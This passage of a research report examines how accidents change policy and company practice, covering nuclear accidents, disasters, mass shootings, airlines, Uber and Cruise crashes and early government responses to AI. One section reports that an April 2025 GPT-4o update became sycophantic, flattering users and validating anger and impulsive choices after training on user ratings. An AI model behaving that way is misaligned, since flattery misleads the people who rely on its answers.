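How fast support returned also depended on distance from the accident. In the United States, Gallup found that 57% of people favoured nuclear power in early March 2011, just before the accident, and 57% again a year later, so any fall in between had disappeared. In Japan, the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* first found more people for restarting reactors than against it in February 2023 (51% to 42%), almost 12 years after the accident. The war in Ukraine had recently pushed up energy prices, so time alone may not have restored support.

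### Who moved first, and what lasted

After the Three Mile Island accident, local people reacted first, by leaving the area. The President and the industry's chief executives acted within two weeks, and the companies' safety body, INPO, opened seven months before the NRC issued its rule on emergency plans. The companies could act quickly because they needed nobody's permission and had the most to lose.

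After Chernobyl, foreign governments acted before the nuclear industry did. The industry's World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) came more than two years after the treaties. The Soviet state owned the plant, so there was no private company for customers or courts to punish, and the people most at risk abroad could press only their own governments. After Fukushima, the German government changed course almost immediately, but opposition to nuclear power had been strong in Germany for decades.

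The institutions created after the accidents outlasted the public protests. A rally against nuclear power in Washington drew at least 65,000 people in May 1979. When the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in October 1985, after more than six years of legal and political argument, about 50 people protested. INPO was still inspecting American plants three decades after the accident, and countries that had joined the two Chernobyl treaties were still meeting about them in 2022.

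An institution can survive and still become less strict. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, argued that the NRC had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress attacked stricter enforcement in the 1990s. Both publications are critical of the industry, but better accident statistics do not disprove their claims, because safety can decline for years before an accident, as it does in the model of NASA.

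### The costs of caution

Fear of nuclear accidents may cause more deaths than it prevents if it leads a country to burn more coal, because air pollution kills people every year. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) estimates that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions if nuclear power had kept growing and displaced fossil fuels.

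They attribute the end of that growth to Three Mile Island, which is hard to reconcile with the cancellations before 1979 and the slower growth in demand for electricity. A country that did not need new power stations would not have built hundreds of reactors, even without the accident. But if the accident were responsible for only 1% of those deaths, that would still be 23,000, more than twice the World Health Organization's estimate for Chernobyl.

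Koomey argues that some tightening of the rules was clearly justified after such a serious accident. On this view, part of the extra cost was necessary to run reactors safely, and earlier plants had avoided paying it. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took until 1990 and cost about $1 billion.

Safer management may also have produced more electricity. A plant with a capacity factor of 91% generates about 65% more than the same plant at 55%, so the improvement since the 1970s added about as much output as building two new reactors for every three that already existed. Safety reforms do not account for all of the improvement, but a plant that avoids breakdowns and emergency shutdowns is usually both safer and more productive.

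The argument that caution was too costly is stronger for Germany than for the United States. Cancelling a planned reactor saves the remaining construction cost, while closing a working one gives up electricity from a plant that is already paid for. Supporters of the German decision reply that it removed a small chance of a very large accident and stopped the country from producing more radioactive waste. The value of removing that risk depends on how likely such an accident was, and German reactors never had one.

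## How often do incidents change policy when all of them are counted?

The disasters behind the medicine laws of 1938 and 1962 show how an accident can lead to new rules, but not how often this happens, because people remember these disasters partly for the laws that followed. Political scientists use the term "selecting on the dependent variable" for choosing cases by the outcome they want to explain.

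Choosing cases by their outcome can badly distort a study's conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed every time.

Researchers have come closest to counting every event of a given kind with natural disasters and mass shootings.

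### Natural disasters in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) started from an international database that contained 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes, epidemics and other natural hazard events from 1970 to 2011. The database includes any event that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help.

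Some countries have far more disasters than others, so the researchers compared each country with its own past. A score of 2 for deaths means a country's disasters in 2007–2011 were twice as deadly as its long-term average. They calculated similar scores for the number of events, the number of people affected and economic losses, and repeated the analysis with averages covering 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

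The researchers measured policy using reports that governments made under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international plan for reducing disaster risk. Governments graded their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities in areas such as early warning, public education and emergency preparedness. The researchers then subtracted each country's average grade for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015.

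Of the 85 countries, 63 reported better policies in the second period, but countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than the others. The relationship between disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative, both before and after the researchers adjusted for national income, starting grades and the type of hazard. Chile and Japan, for example, both had economic losses far above their 30-year averages. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement, while Japan, which had just suffered the 2011 tsunami, reported none.

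The grades measure general disaster preparedness, so they may not reflect specific decisions such as Japan's shutdown of its reactors after Fukushima.

Nobody outside the governments verified the grades. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that countries had little reason to cheat, because the grades brought neither money nor penalties. But a disaster could still change how honestly officials grade themselves. An agency that discovers its warning system does not work may lower its grade just as it starts to repair the system, which would hide some real reform.

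The study also covered a short period. Congress took about six years after Bhopal to add duties to prevent accidents, and the study would miss many reforms that took that long.

A high severity score does not always mean a catastrophe, either. Australia's score of 2.94 for deaths came from only 21 deaths in floods and storms. The study is good evidence that more or worse disasters than usual do not generally lead to better policy, but it is weaker evidence about the rare disaster that shocks a whole country.

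The results for cities are similar, with one exception. Researchers compared 673 disasters between 2013 and 2018 with 3,604 protective measures that 549 cities around the world reported in 2018 and 2019. The number of deaths generally made no difference to how many measures cities reported. Cities did report more measures against a kind of disaster when it had caused greater economic damage, but only in countries that were politically stable or tended to appoint officials on merit. Cities in regions with more disasters reported fewer measures against hazards that had not recently hit them. A city that has just had a flood may therefore be less likely to prepare for a heatwave.

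### Gun bills and gun laws after mass shootings

Mass shootings have a human cause, and researchers can compare the 50 US state legislatures. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills introduced in those legislatures between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They counted shootings that killed at least four people, excluding those related to gangs or drugs and most killings within families.

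Luca and colleagues then compared the change in a state that had a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period. If a state goes from 16 gun bills to 20 after a shooting, while other states go from 16 to 17, the estimated effect of the shooting is about three bills, because the state would probably have had one more anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if nothing else that affects gun bills tends to happen at the same time as shootings. Of 32 possible influences they checked, only unemployment predicted shootings. Unemployment was associated with fewer gun bills, so it cannot explain an increase.

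A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills the following year by 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. The increase was larger when more people died and when the shooting got more coverage. Each hour of gun-related stories on the national evening news in the ten days from the shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But deadlier shootings get more coverage, so their effects are hard to separate. Eisensee and Strömberg could do this for disaster relief because they had thousands of disasters and could use the Olympics, while Luca and colleagues had only 169 shootings.

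Legislators respond to attention as well as to harm. Mass shootings cause about 0.13% of American gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting leads to as many new bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun murders.

The effect on laws was much less certain. Across all states, the number of gun laws rose by an estimated 9% after a mass shooting, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The results also depended on which party controlled the legislature.

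| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more (not significant) |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more (not significant) |
| Laws loosening gun rules | 115% more | fewer (not significant) |
| Laws tightening gun rules | no significant change | no significant change |

In Republican states, shootings were followed by more than twice as many laws making guns *easier* to buy, own or carry. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state's Republican legislature passed a law that allowed schools to arm teachers, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Supporters argued that an armed teacher could stop an attacker. Poliquin explains that both parties use shootings to propose bills that fit their existing ideology.

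The failure to find an effect on stricter laws needs more caution, because a real increase could easily have gone undetected. Two people read a summary of each law, and Luca and colleagues used only the laws that both readers called tightening or both called loosening. That left 37% of the laws, or slightly less than one per state per year, so a doubling may mean only one extra law. The study did find an increase in stricter laws, under both parties, after shootings that killed at least 10 people, but this is based on only 11 cases.

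The comparison between states also leaves out any nationwide response to a shooting. The data end in 2014, and according to Poliquin, later shootings energised the gun-control movement, so the pattern may have changed.

### Did legislators change their votes?

A legislature can consider more bills and pass more laws without any of its members changing their minds. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025) looks at individual votes instead. Chen and Kappelman took 15,299 state gun bills that the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence, had classified as strengthening gun control, weakening it or neither. They used the votes on these bills to give 14,585 legislators a score for each year from 2011 to 2022. They then compared 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with legislators who never had one.

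The shootings had almost no effect on the scores. The estimate rules out an average shift of more than about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between legislators. Scores did not shift measurably among Democrats or Republicans, or after school shootings or the deadliest attacks. The affected districts also did not tend to choose legislators with different views on guns in later elections.

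Even in the obvious counterexample, the Sandy Hook school shooting in Connecticut, most of the change in the local state senator's voting seems to have come before the shooting. A gunman killed 20 children and six staff at the school on 14 December 2012, and the senator, John McKinney, who was the Republican leader in the state senate, helped to pass a strict gun law afterwards. But by Chen and Kappelman's scores, nearly all of his shift happened in 2012, and only about two weeks of that year remained after the shooting. They also found that shifts as large as his were about as common among legislators who had no shooting in their district.

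Party pressure may explain why so few legislators changed position. A Republican legislator in California told Chen and Kappelman that, after a shooting in the district, party leaders warned that every tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm the threat, but they confirmed that the legislator did not tweet about gun proposals for 181 days.

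Opponents of new rules can also become more active after an incident. The Stanford Daily's *Pro-gun groups spend big in elections after school shootings, researchers find* (2026) reports that these groups spend heavily after school shootings and suggests that this may be one reason why Congress has done so little. PsyPost's *Mass shootings increase local voter turnout but do not shift presidential choices* describes a study by Kelsey Shoub and Kevin Morris of shootings around the 2016 and 2020 elections, which found that more people voted locally but presidential choices did not shift.

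### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Thomas Birkland found a more positive effect, partly by asking about attention first. *After Disaster* (1997) examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland recalls that the earlier work measured how much the agenda grew around each event, but not what people said about it. More damage and news coverage generally went with more attention to the problem, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, but what happened next varied greatly between the four types of event.

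The clearest contrast is between earthquakes and hurricanes. In the lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) listed 16 laws, programmes and official studies that followed earthquakes, mostly in California. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 led to stronger school buildings, and the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to new rules for hospitals and a law on mapping dangerous faults. Birkland could think of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had as much influence on state policy.

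Geddes's objection applies to a list of laws passed after earthquakes, because the list leaves out earthquakes that changed nothing. A comparison with hurricanes is more useful, since hurricanes also destroy buildings and kill people but seldom led to such laws.

Birkland's main explanation is that California had many engineers and earth scientists who, between disasters, kept pressing for better protection. At congressional hearings on earthquakes, witnesses who were not discussing a specific event mostly talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake risk. At hurricane hearings, witnesses mostly talked about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a specific storm.

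The remedies also differed. Engineers can make buildings more resistant to earthquakes, but protection against hurricanes often requires unpopular limits on where people may build. Forecasters can also warn people of a coming hurricane, which makes hurricanes less frightening than earthquakes and reduces the pressure to prepare years ahead.

### Activity, law and direction

These results are largely consistent because they concern different stages of policymaking. A single legislator can introduce a bill and a committee can hold a hearing, so a burst of attention may be enough for either. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) found that bursts of news have a disproportionate effect on the number of congressional hearings. But attention does not create the majority needed to pass a law.

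More attention can still produce some laws even if nobody changes position. About 16% of the gun bills in Luca and colleagues' data became law. If the 2.4 extra bills after a shooting had the same chance, they would produce about two extra laws for every five shootings. The majority party would decide which bills passed, so the laws would mostly follow its existing views.

An event does not settle what the remedy should be. Birkland came to think that large events become symbols, and that each side gives them whatever meaning suits its goals. Opponents of change also try to delay action until the discussion moves from the danger to the cost of preventing it.

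Gun policy may also fail to change because passionate supporters and opponents of gun laws can block one another. Disaster policy, by contrast, has few committed groups outside the experts, which is why Birkland calls it a "policy without publics". A flood may therefore lead to little reform even when hardly anyone opposes change.

### How far AI incidents are similar

AI incidents can draw sudden attention, as earthquakes and shootings do, but people may learn more from them. Californians already know that earthquakes happen, and Luca and colleagues point out that a shooting can focus attention without revealing anything new about which policies work. An early failure of a new technology reveals more about future risks, so officials have a better reason to change their minds than the legislators in Chen and Kappelman's study had.

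Party positions on guns were also fixed long before most of these shootings. Politicians who have not yet committed themselves on AI can change position more easily. But the parties could also take opposite sides over an incident, and later incidents would then have less effect.

The biggest difference between AI and natural hazards is that a few companies make the most advanced AI systems. Governments can negotiate with these companies, and a company can withdraw or change a product within days of a failure. A count of new laws would not include such changes. Blame is also easier to assign when there are so few companies, but each has a strong reason to spend money on influencing any law that follows. In these respects AI is more like nuclear power and aircraft.

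The effect of AI incidents on laws will also be harder to measure. The comparison between states worked because each shooting happened in one state, which left the others as a comparison group. When a widely used AI system fails, every state and many countries hear about it on the same day, so there may be no unaffected group. Researchers could instead compare incidents that happened on busy and quiet news days, as Eisensee and Strömberg did with natural disasters, but they would need many otherwise similar incidents.

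## What do companies change after an incident, and does it last?

A company changes after an incident only if its managers see the failure as their problem, and they often do not when it happened at another company.

### Which outside events does an industry notice?

Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, examined how the American chemical industry reacted to eight environmental events. They paired four famous events with four similar ones and counted the articles about each in the trade magazine *Chemical Week* and two national newspapers. Six of the eight appear here, with the number of articles in the year after each event.

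| Event | *Chemical Week* | *New York Times* | *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuyahoga River fire, 1969 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Love Canal health emergency, 1978 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill, 1979 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | 2 | 124 | 108 |
| *Silent Spring* published, 1962 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| *The Limits to Growth* published, 1972 | 1 | 14 | 3 |

The chemical industry paid more attention to an incident when outsiders blamed the industry for it. Love Canal was a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built on and around a chemical company's buried waste, and reporters soon asked how other chemical companies had disposed of theirs. When oily waste caught fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, the local newspaper treated the fire as an embarrassment to the city and named no company. Heavy press coverage did not always draw the industry's attention.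 The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill got by far the most coverage in newspapers but only two articles in *Chemical Week*.

The chemical industry also paid attention to events that threatened its self-image. *Chemical Week* covered the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because of the chemicals used to break up the oil, some of them made by an Exxon subsidiary. Attention lasted longest when the industry and its critics kept arguing about who was responsible, as they did over *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides.

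Eight events can suggest these explanations but are too few to test them. A trade magazine's coverage also reflects what its editors thought would interest the industry, which may differ from what executives did.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

Airlines are a good place to look for learning, because American investigators publish the causes of their accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, with recent years counting for more. The basic index is

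diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose accidents all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four causes in equal shares scores 1.39.

Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. A rise of about 2 points in the index of how varied the causes were, measured across all of an airline's recent events, was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. For comparison, the largest airlines had 1.18 per 100,000 departures and medium-sized regional airlines had 8.78.

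An airline executive's story suggests why varied causes might help. A pilot at the airline took off without removing ice from the plane, and within a year a mechanic forgot to replace some engine covers. The two mistakes looked unrelated until the airline realised that both people had been hurrying to keep flights on time. If two pilots had forgotten the ice, the airline might have blamed them and looked no further. However, the largest airlines showed no benefit from varied causes, perhaps because information spreads poorly in complex organisations.

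Airlines learn less from near misses than from accidents. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that an airline's safety improved after accidents, whether its own or another airline's, according to The Enterprise. Near misses led to improvement only when the signs of danger were obvious. NASA likewise did little after insulation broke off and damaged a booster during a successful flight of the space shuttle *Atlantis*. When insulation later destroyed *Columbia* and killed its crew of seven, investigators recommended 29 changes, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

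Companies can learn more from other companies' failures than from their own. In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) found this among American freight railways between 1975 and 2001. The railways learned these lessons mostly from regulation and outside investigators' recommendations, so they did not have to work out for themselves what had gone wrong elsewhere.

Much of this research uses a method that can show learning from failure where there was none, which is a serious problem. The method predicts whether an attempt will fail from the numbers of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) tested it on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. Each past failure still appeared to reduce the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk.

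This happens because the attempts before the first failure are all successes, as are those between the first failure and the second. Within each stretch, the failure always comes when the number of past successes is highest. The method's estimates therefore show successes making failure more likely and past failures bringing the risk back down.

When Bennett and Snyder used a better method on liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. They list the airline study, an earlier railway study by Baum and Dahlin and a study of satellite launches among the studies with similar designs, but they did not rerun any of them. Their criticism applies less to the finding about varied causes than to the others. Haunschild and Sullivan also found it when they averaged the variety of causes within each event, and that average does not rise just because an airline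 has had more accidents.

### Learning, then forgetting

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that organisations' focus swings between safety and other goals. They developed the idea from NASA's loss of *Challenger* in 1986 and, later, *Columbia*, and tested it on drug companies. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as a drug withdrawal for safety reasons (UT Austin News, *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 2016).

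After such an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles linked to new clinical trials. The caution then faded, which the researchers blame on staff turnover, reorganisations, new executives, pressure from investors and the complacency that follows a long period without errors. They found no company in the sample that was equally good at safety and innovation at the same time.

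Patents and trials show where a company puts its effort, but not whether its drugs became safer. The regulator may also have prompted some of the extra testing. Still, the pattern fits Cooke's simulated mine, and it comes from real companies, whereas Cooke wrote forgetting into the model's equations.

Safety gains after an accident also seem to fade in real mines. A fatal accident in an American coal mine reduced the likelihood of another by about 85%, but the effect had disappeared after five years, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. Five years is a long time for an AI company, which may replace its main product several times in that period.

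### Uber after the death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. After it detected the emergency, it waited one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while the computer was driving. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been watching a television programme on a phone.

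Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck group, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents. Uber had also recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

After the crash, Uber stopped all its tests on public roads, settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and closed its Arizona operation. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with two operators in each car, lower speeds and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had also removed the one-second delay. The self-driving unit had no safety division at the time of the crash, and Uber afterwards began to build a formal system for managing safety.

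These reforms covered much more than the software that failed to recognise a pedestrian. But in December 2020 Uber, which was losing money, handed the unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in it, so nobody can know whether Uber would have kept the reforms once memories of the crash had faded.

Other companies disagreed about whether the crash concerned them. Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests on public roads, while the head of Waymo, Google's sister company, said they were confident that Waymo's cars could have handled the situation. Both reactions fit Hoffman and Ocasio's account. A company can accept that people will blame the whole industry, or it can try to keep the blame on one competitor.

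### Cruise and its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's apparent cover-up did it more damage than the collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging when they met the day after the collision. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees already knew. Staff had tried to play regulators the full video, but the internet connection was poor, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

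California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to fix their software. The chief executive resigned that month. In December Cruise dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

After the incident, Cruise repaired the fault and replaced many of the people who dealt with regulators. In 2024 it put some cars back on the road with human drivers. That November it admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty. A month later General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The penalties were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise, so the lost permits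 probably mattered far more.

### OpenAI and the flattering chatbot

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later.

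On 2 May, OpenAI published a second explanation of what had gone wrong. When training the model, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward had weakened another that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

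OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics were good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users complained that it soon restored the model for paying customers and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. GPT-4o remained available until February 2026.

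*Will there be warning shots?*, an *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page by campaigners who want to halt advanced AI development, cites sycophancy as evidence that AI companies do not really investigate failures. It argues that they retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, because nobody can trace its cause inside the model. It contrasts this with the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, which NASA's engineers traced to probable faults in the wiring and cooling system.

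The argument is partly right. OpenAI identified a change in training that had probably caused the problem, so it did more than retrain the model until the problem went away. But it did not show how flattery arises inside the model, so it could not be sure of removing it. The company also had a commercial reason to keep some of the warmth that users liked.

### What companies tell investors

American public companies have to describe their main risks in an annual filing. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 stock index disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common, at 38%, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Arize AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, found a similar increase among the Fortune 500: 281 companies named AI as a risk in their filings in 2024, compared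 with 49 two years earlier.

An increase this fast probably comes more from the spread of AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 than from any incident. A company that has just started using chatbots to answer customers has a new risk to report, even if it has never had a problem.

Fear of lawsuits also encourages these warnings. American law gives companies some protection against lawsuits over wrong forecasts if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings, and investors may sue a company for leaving out a risk that later causes losses. Companies lose almost nothing by adding an unnecessary paragraph, and once several have included one, leaving it out looks careless. Specific disclosures would be better evidence of awareness, such as named failures, spending on prevention, or a warning that a particular product may be late.

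Share prices are harder for lawyers to influence. In an event study, researchers estimate how much a share would have moved anyway and subtract that from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and β is how strongly the share normally responds to the market. On 8 February 2023, for example, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by 7.7% after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong, while the market fell by about 1.1%. If α was 0 and β was 1, the abnormal return was about −6.6%, a loss of tens of billions of dollars.

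The factual error about a telescope was too minor to justify such a large fall in Google's share price. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented an AI-powered version of its search engine the day before. A fall in the share price after an AI failure may therefore push a company to release products faster.

None of the three cases above allows a clean event study. Uber did not go public until 2019, and OpenAI was still private in 2025. General Motors (GM) was publicly traded, but on the day California suspended Cruise's permits, GM also withdrew its profit forecast and a strike spread to one of its most profitable factories.

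When many comparable companies have public shares, researchers can study how an incident at one affects the others. Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental disclosures, regulatory costs, and changes in firm value*, examined 47 other chemical companies after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. Their shares also fell, but the drop was smaller for companies that had said more about environmental matters in their last annual report. Investors may have taken disclosure as a sign that a company was ready for stricter rules. Disclosure can therefore help a company even if its managers do not believe what they wrote.

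### Who makes a company change?

Liability gives companies a strong reason to settle quickly, but a settlement can end a case before a court hears the evidence. A company also has less reason to examine itself if it expects others to blame the person operating its system. In Uber's case, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

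Customers can encourage or discourage lasting changes. *From Incidents to Insights* found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than ordinary users do. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month of one incident that harmed an organisation, but published only a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016. OpenAI's users helped expose the model's flattery in April 2025, and four months later other users demanded that the company bring the model back.

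Employees often see problems first, as Miller did at Uber and the expert testers did at OpenAI. Their influence depends on whether anyone has the authority to delay a release on their advice. If they leave, the company loses the people most likely to remember why a safeguard exists.

Insurers could charge careless companies more, as the American nuclear industry's insurer does. But they need enough data to tell which companies are careless, and they may refuse to cover a new technology. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. An exclusion encourages caution by leaving the company with the whole loss, but it also removes an outsider who might have inspected the company.

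Competition mostly discourages lasting change. Waymo continued to carry passengers while Cruise's cars were off the road, so each month of caution put Cruise at a greater disadvantage. Nuclear companies had a reason to inspect one another, because each expected the public to blame it for the others' failures. AI companies will lack that reason as long as each expects the public to blame only the company that failed.

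### Do companies fix the fault and leave the cause?

The best statistical test of this claim is Haunschild and Sullivan's study of airlines. If companies removed the causes of their accidents, airlines that had many maintenance errors should later have had fewer of them. In general, they did not. Past errors of one kind reduced later errors of the same kind only among accidents with a single cause. Bennett and Snyder criticize a method that finds learning where there is none. Their criticism may apply to this study too, but that flaw would not easily explain a failure to find learning.

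The AI cases are less clear examples than Boeing of a company repairing one fault and leaving a deeper weakness in place. Boeing's fix for MCAS worked, but its factories remained badly supervised. Uber and Cruise corrected their software and also changed how they managed safety and who was in charge, after regulators or investigators had exposed the wider problem. Both self-driving programmes ended before anyone could see whether the changes lasted. OpenAI corrected the training signal and added tests, but its business still depended on people enjoying conversations with its models.

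Companies rarely explain their failures this fully. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 962 incidents in a public database, whose editors had tagged 163 reports as responses. Only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or user of the AI system. In all five, the company said it intended to learn but didn't explain what it had learned or what it would do differently. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and relied mainly on news reports, so they will have missed some. A company may also fix a problem thoroughly without telling anyone.

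The Tempe crash shows how much an outside investigation can reveal. In a 2022 study, Carl Macrae used public reports, including those of the official investigators, to identify 24 sources of risk behind Herzberg's death, ranging from technology to company culture. Other developers could learn from all of them, much as the freight railways learned from recommendations written after someone else's accident. Most AI incidents don't get an investigation like this, so other companies have only news stories and whatever the company responsible chooses to publish.

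## How did governments respond to AI incidents and alarms before July 2026?

Governments can order investigations and write rules that bind every company. Their interest in using these powers on AI rose sharply in 2023, fell in 2024 and 2025, and rose again in 2026. The economist Anthony Downs described a similar pattern in American politics half a century earlier.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

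In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Downs argued that Americans seldom pay close attention to one domestic problem for long, even if it remains unsolved. Public interest goes through five stages:

1. A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but few other people notice.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, who also expect the government to solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
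4. Some people become discouraged, others avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. A newer issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes created in the second stage usually survive, so it still gets more attention than it did at the start.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful group, and if it was not exciting in itself. The first two conditions fit AI in the early 2020s quite well, but the third fits badly because companies keep releasing models that give journalists something new to write about.

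Downs relied on observation, without data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In welfare policy there were 11 such changes in the 1930s, 10 in the 1940s and 7 in the 1950s. The number jumped to 35 in the 1960s, when President Johnson declared a "war on poverty", and fell only to 25 in the following period. Across the policy areas that allowed this comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

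They also found that most later activity replaced existing organisations with new ones that dealt with similar problems. For example, Congress turned the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Downs had cited as an organisation that survived, into a different agency in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981. Counting organisations doesn't measure what they achieved, so the higher floor applies to government activity and not necessarily to safety.

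### The surge after ChatGPT

Before 2022, AI was in the first stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019. Members of Congress wrote 1,477 of them, fewer than one per member per year, while the public wrote 4.9 million. About 28% of Congress's posts dealt with ethical and social questions, compared with 5% of the public's.

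OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release let millions of people see what AI could do, although it was not an accident and had no identifiable victims. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and it eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

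On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests new models.

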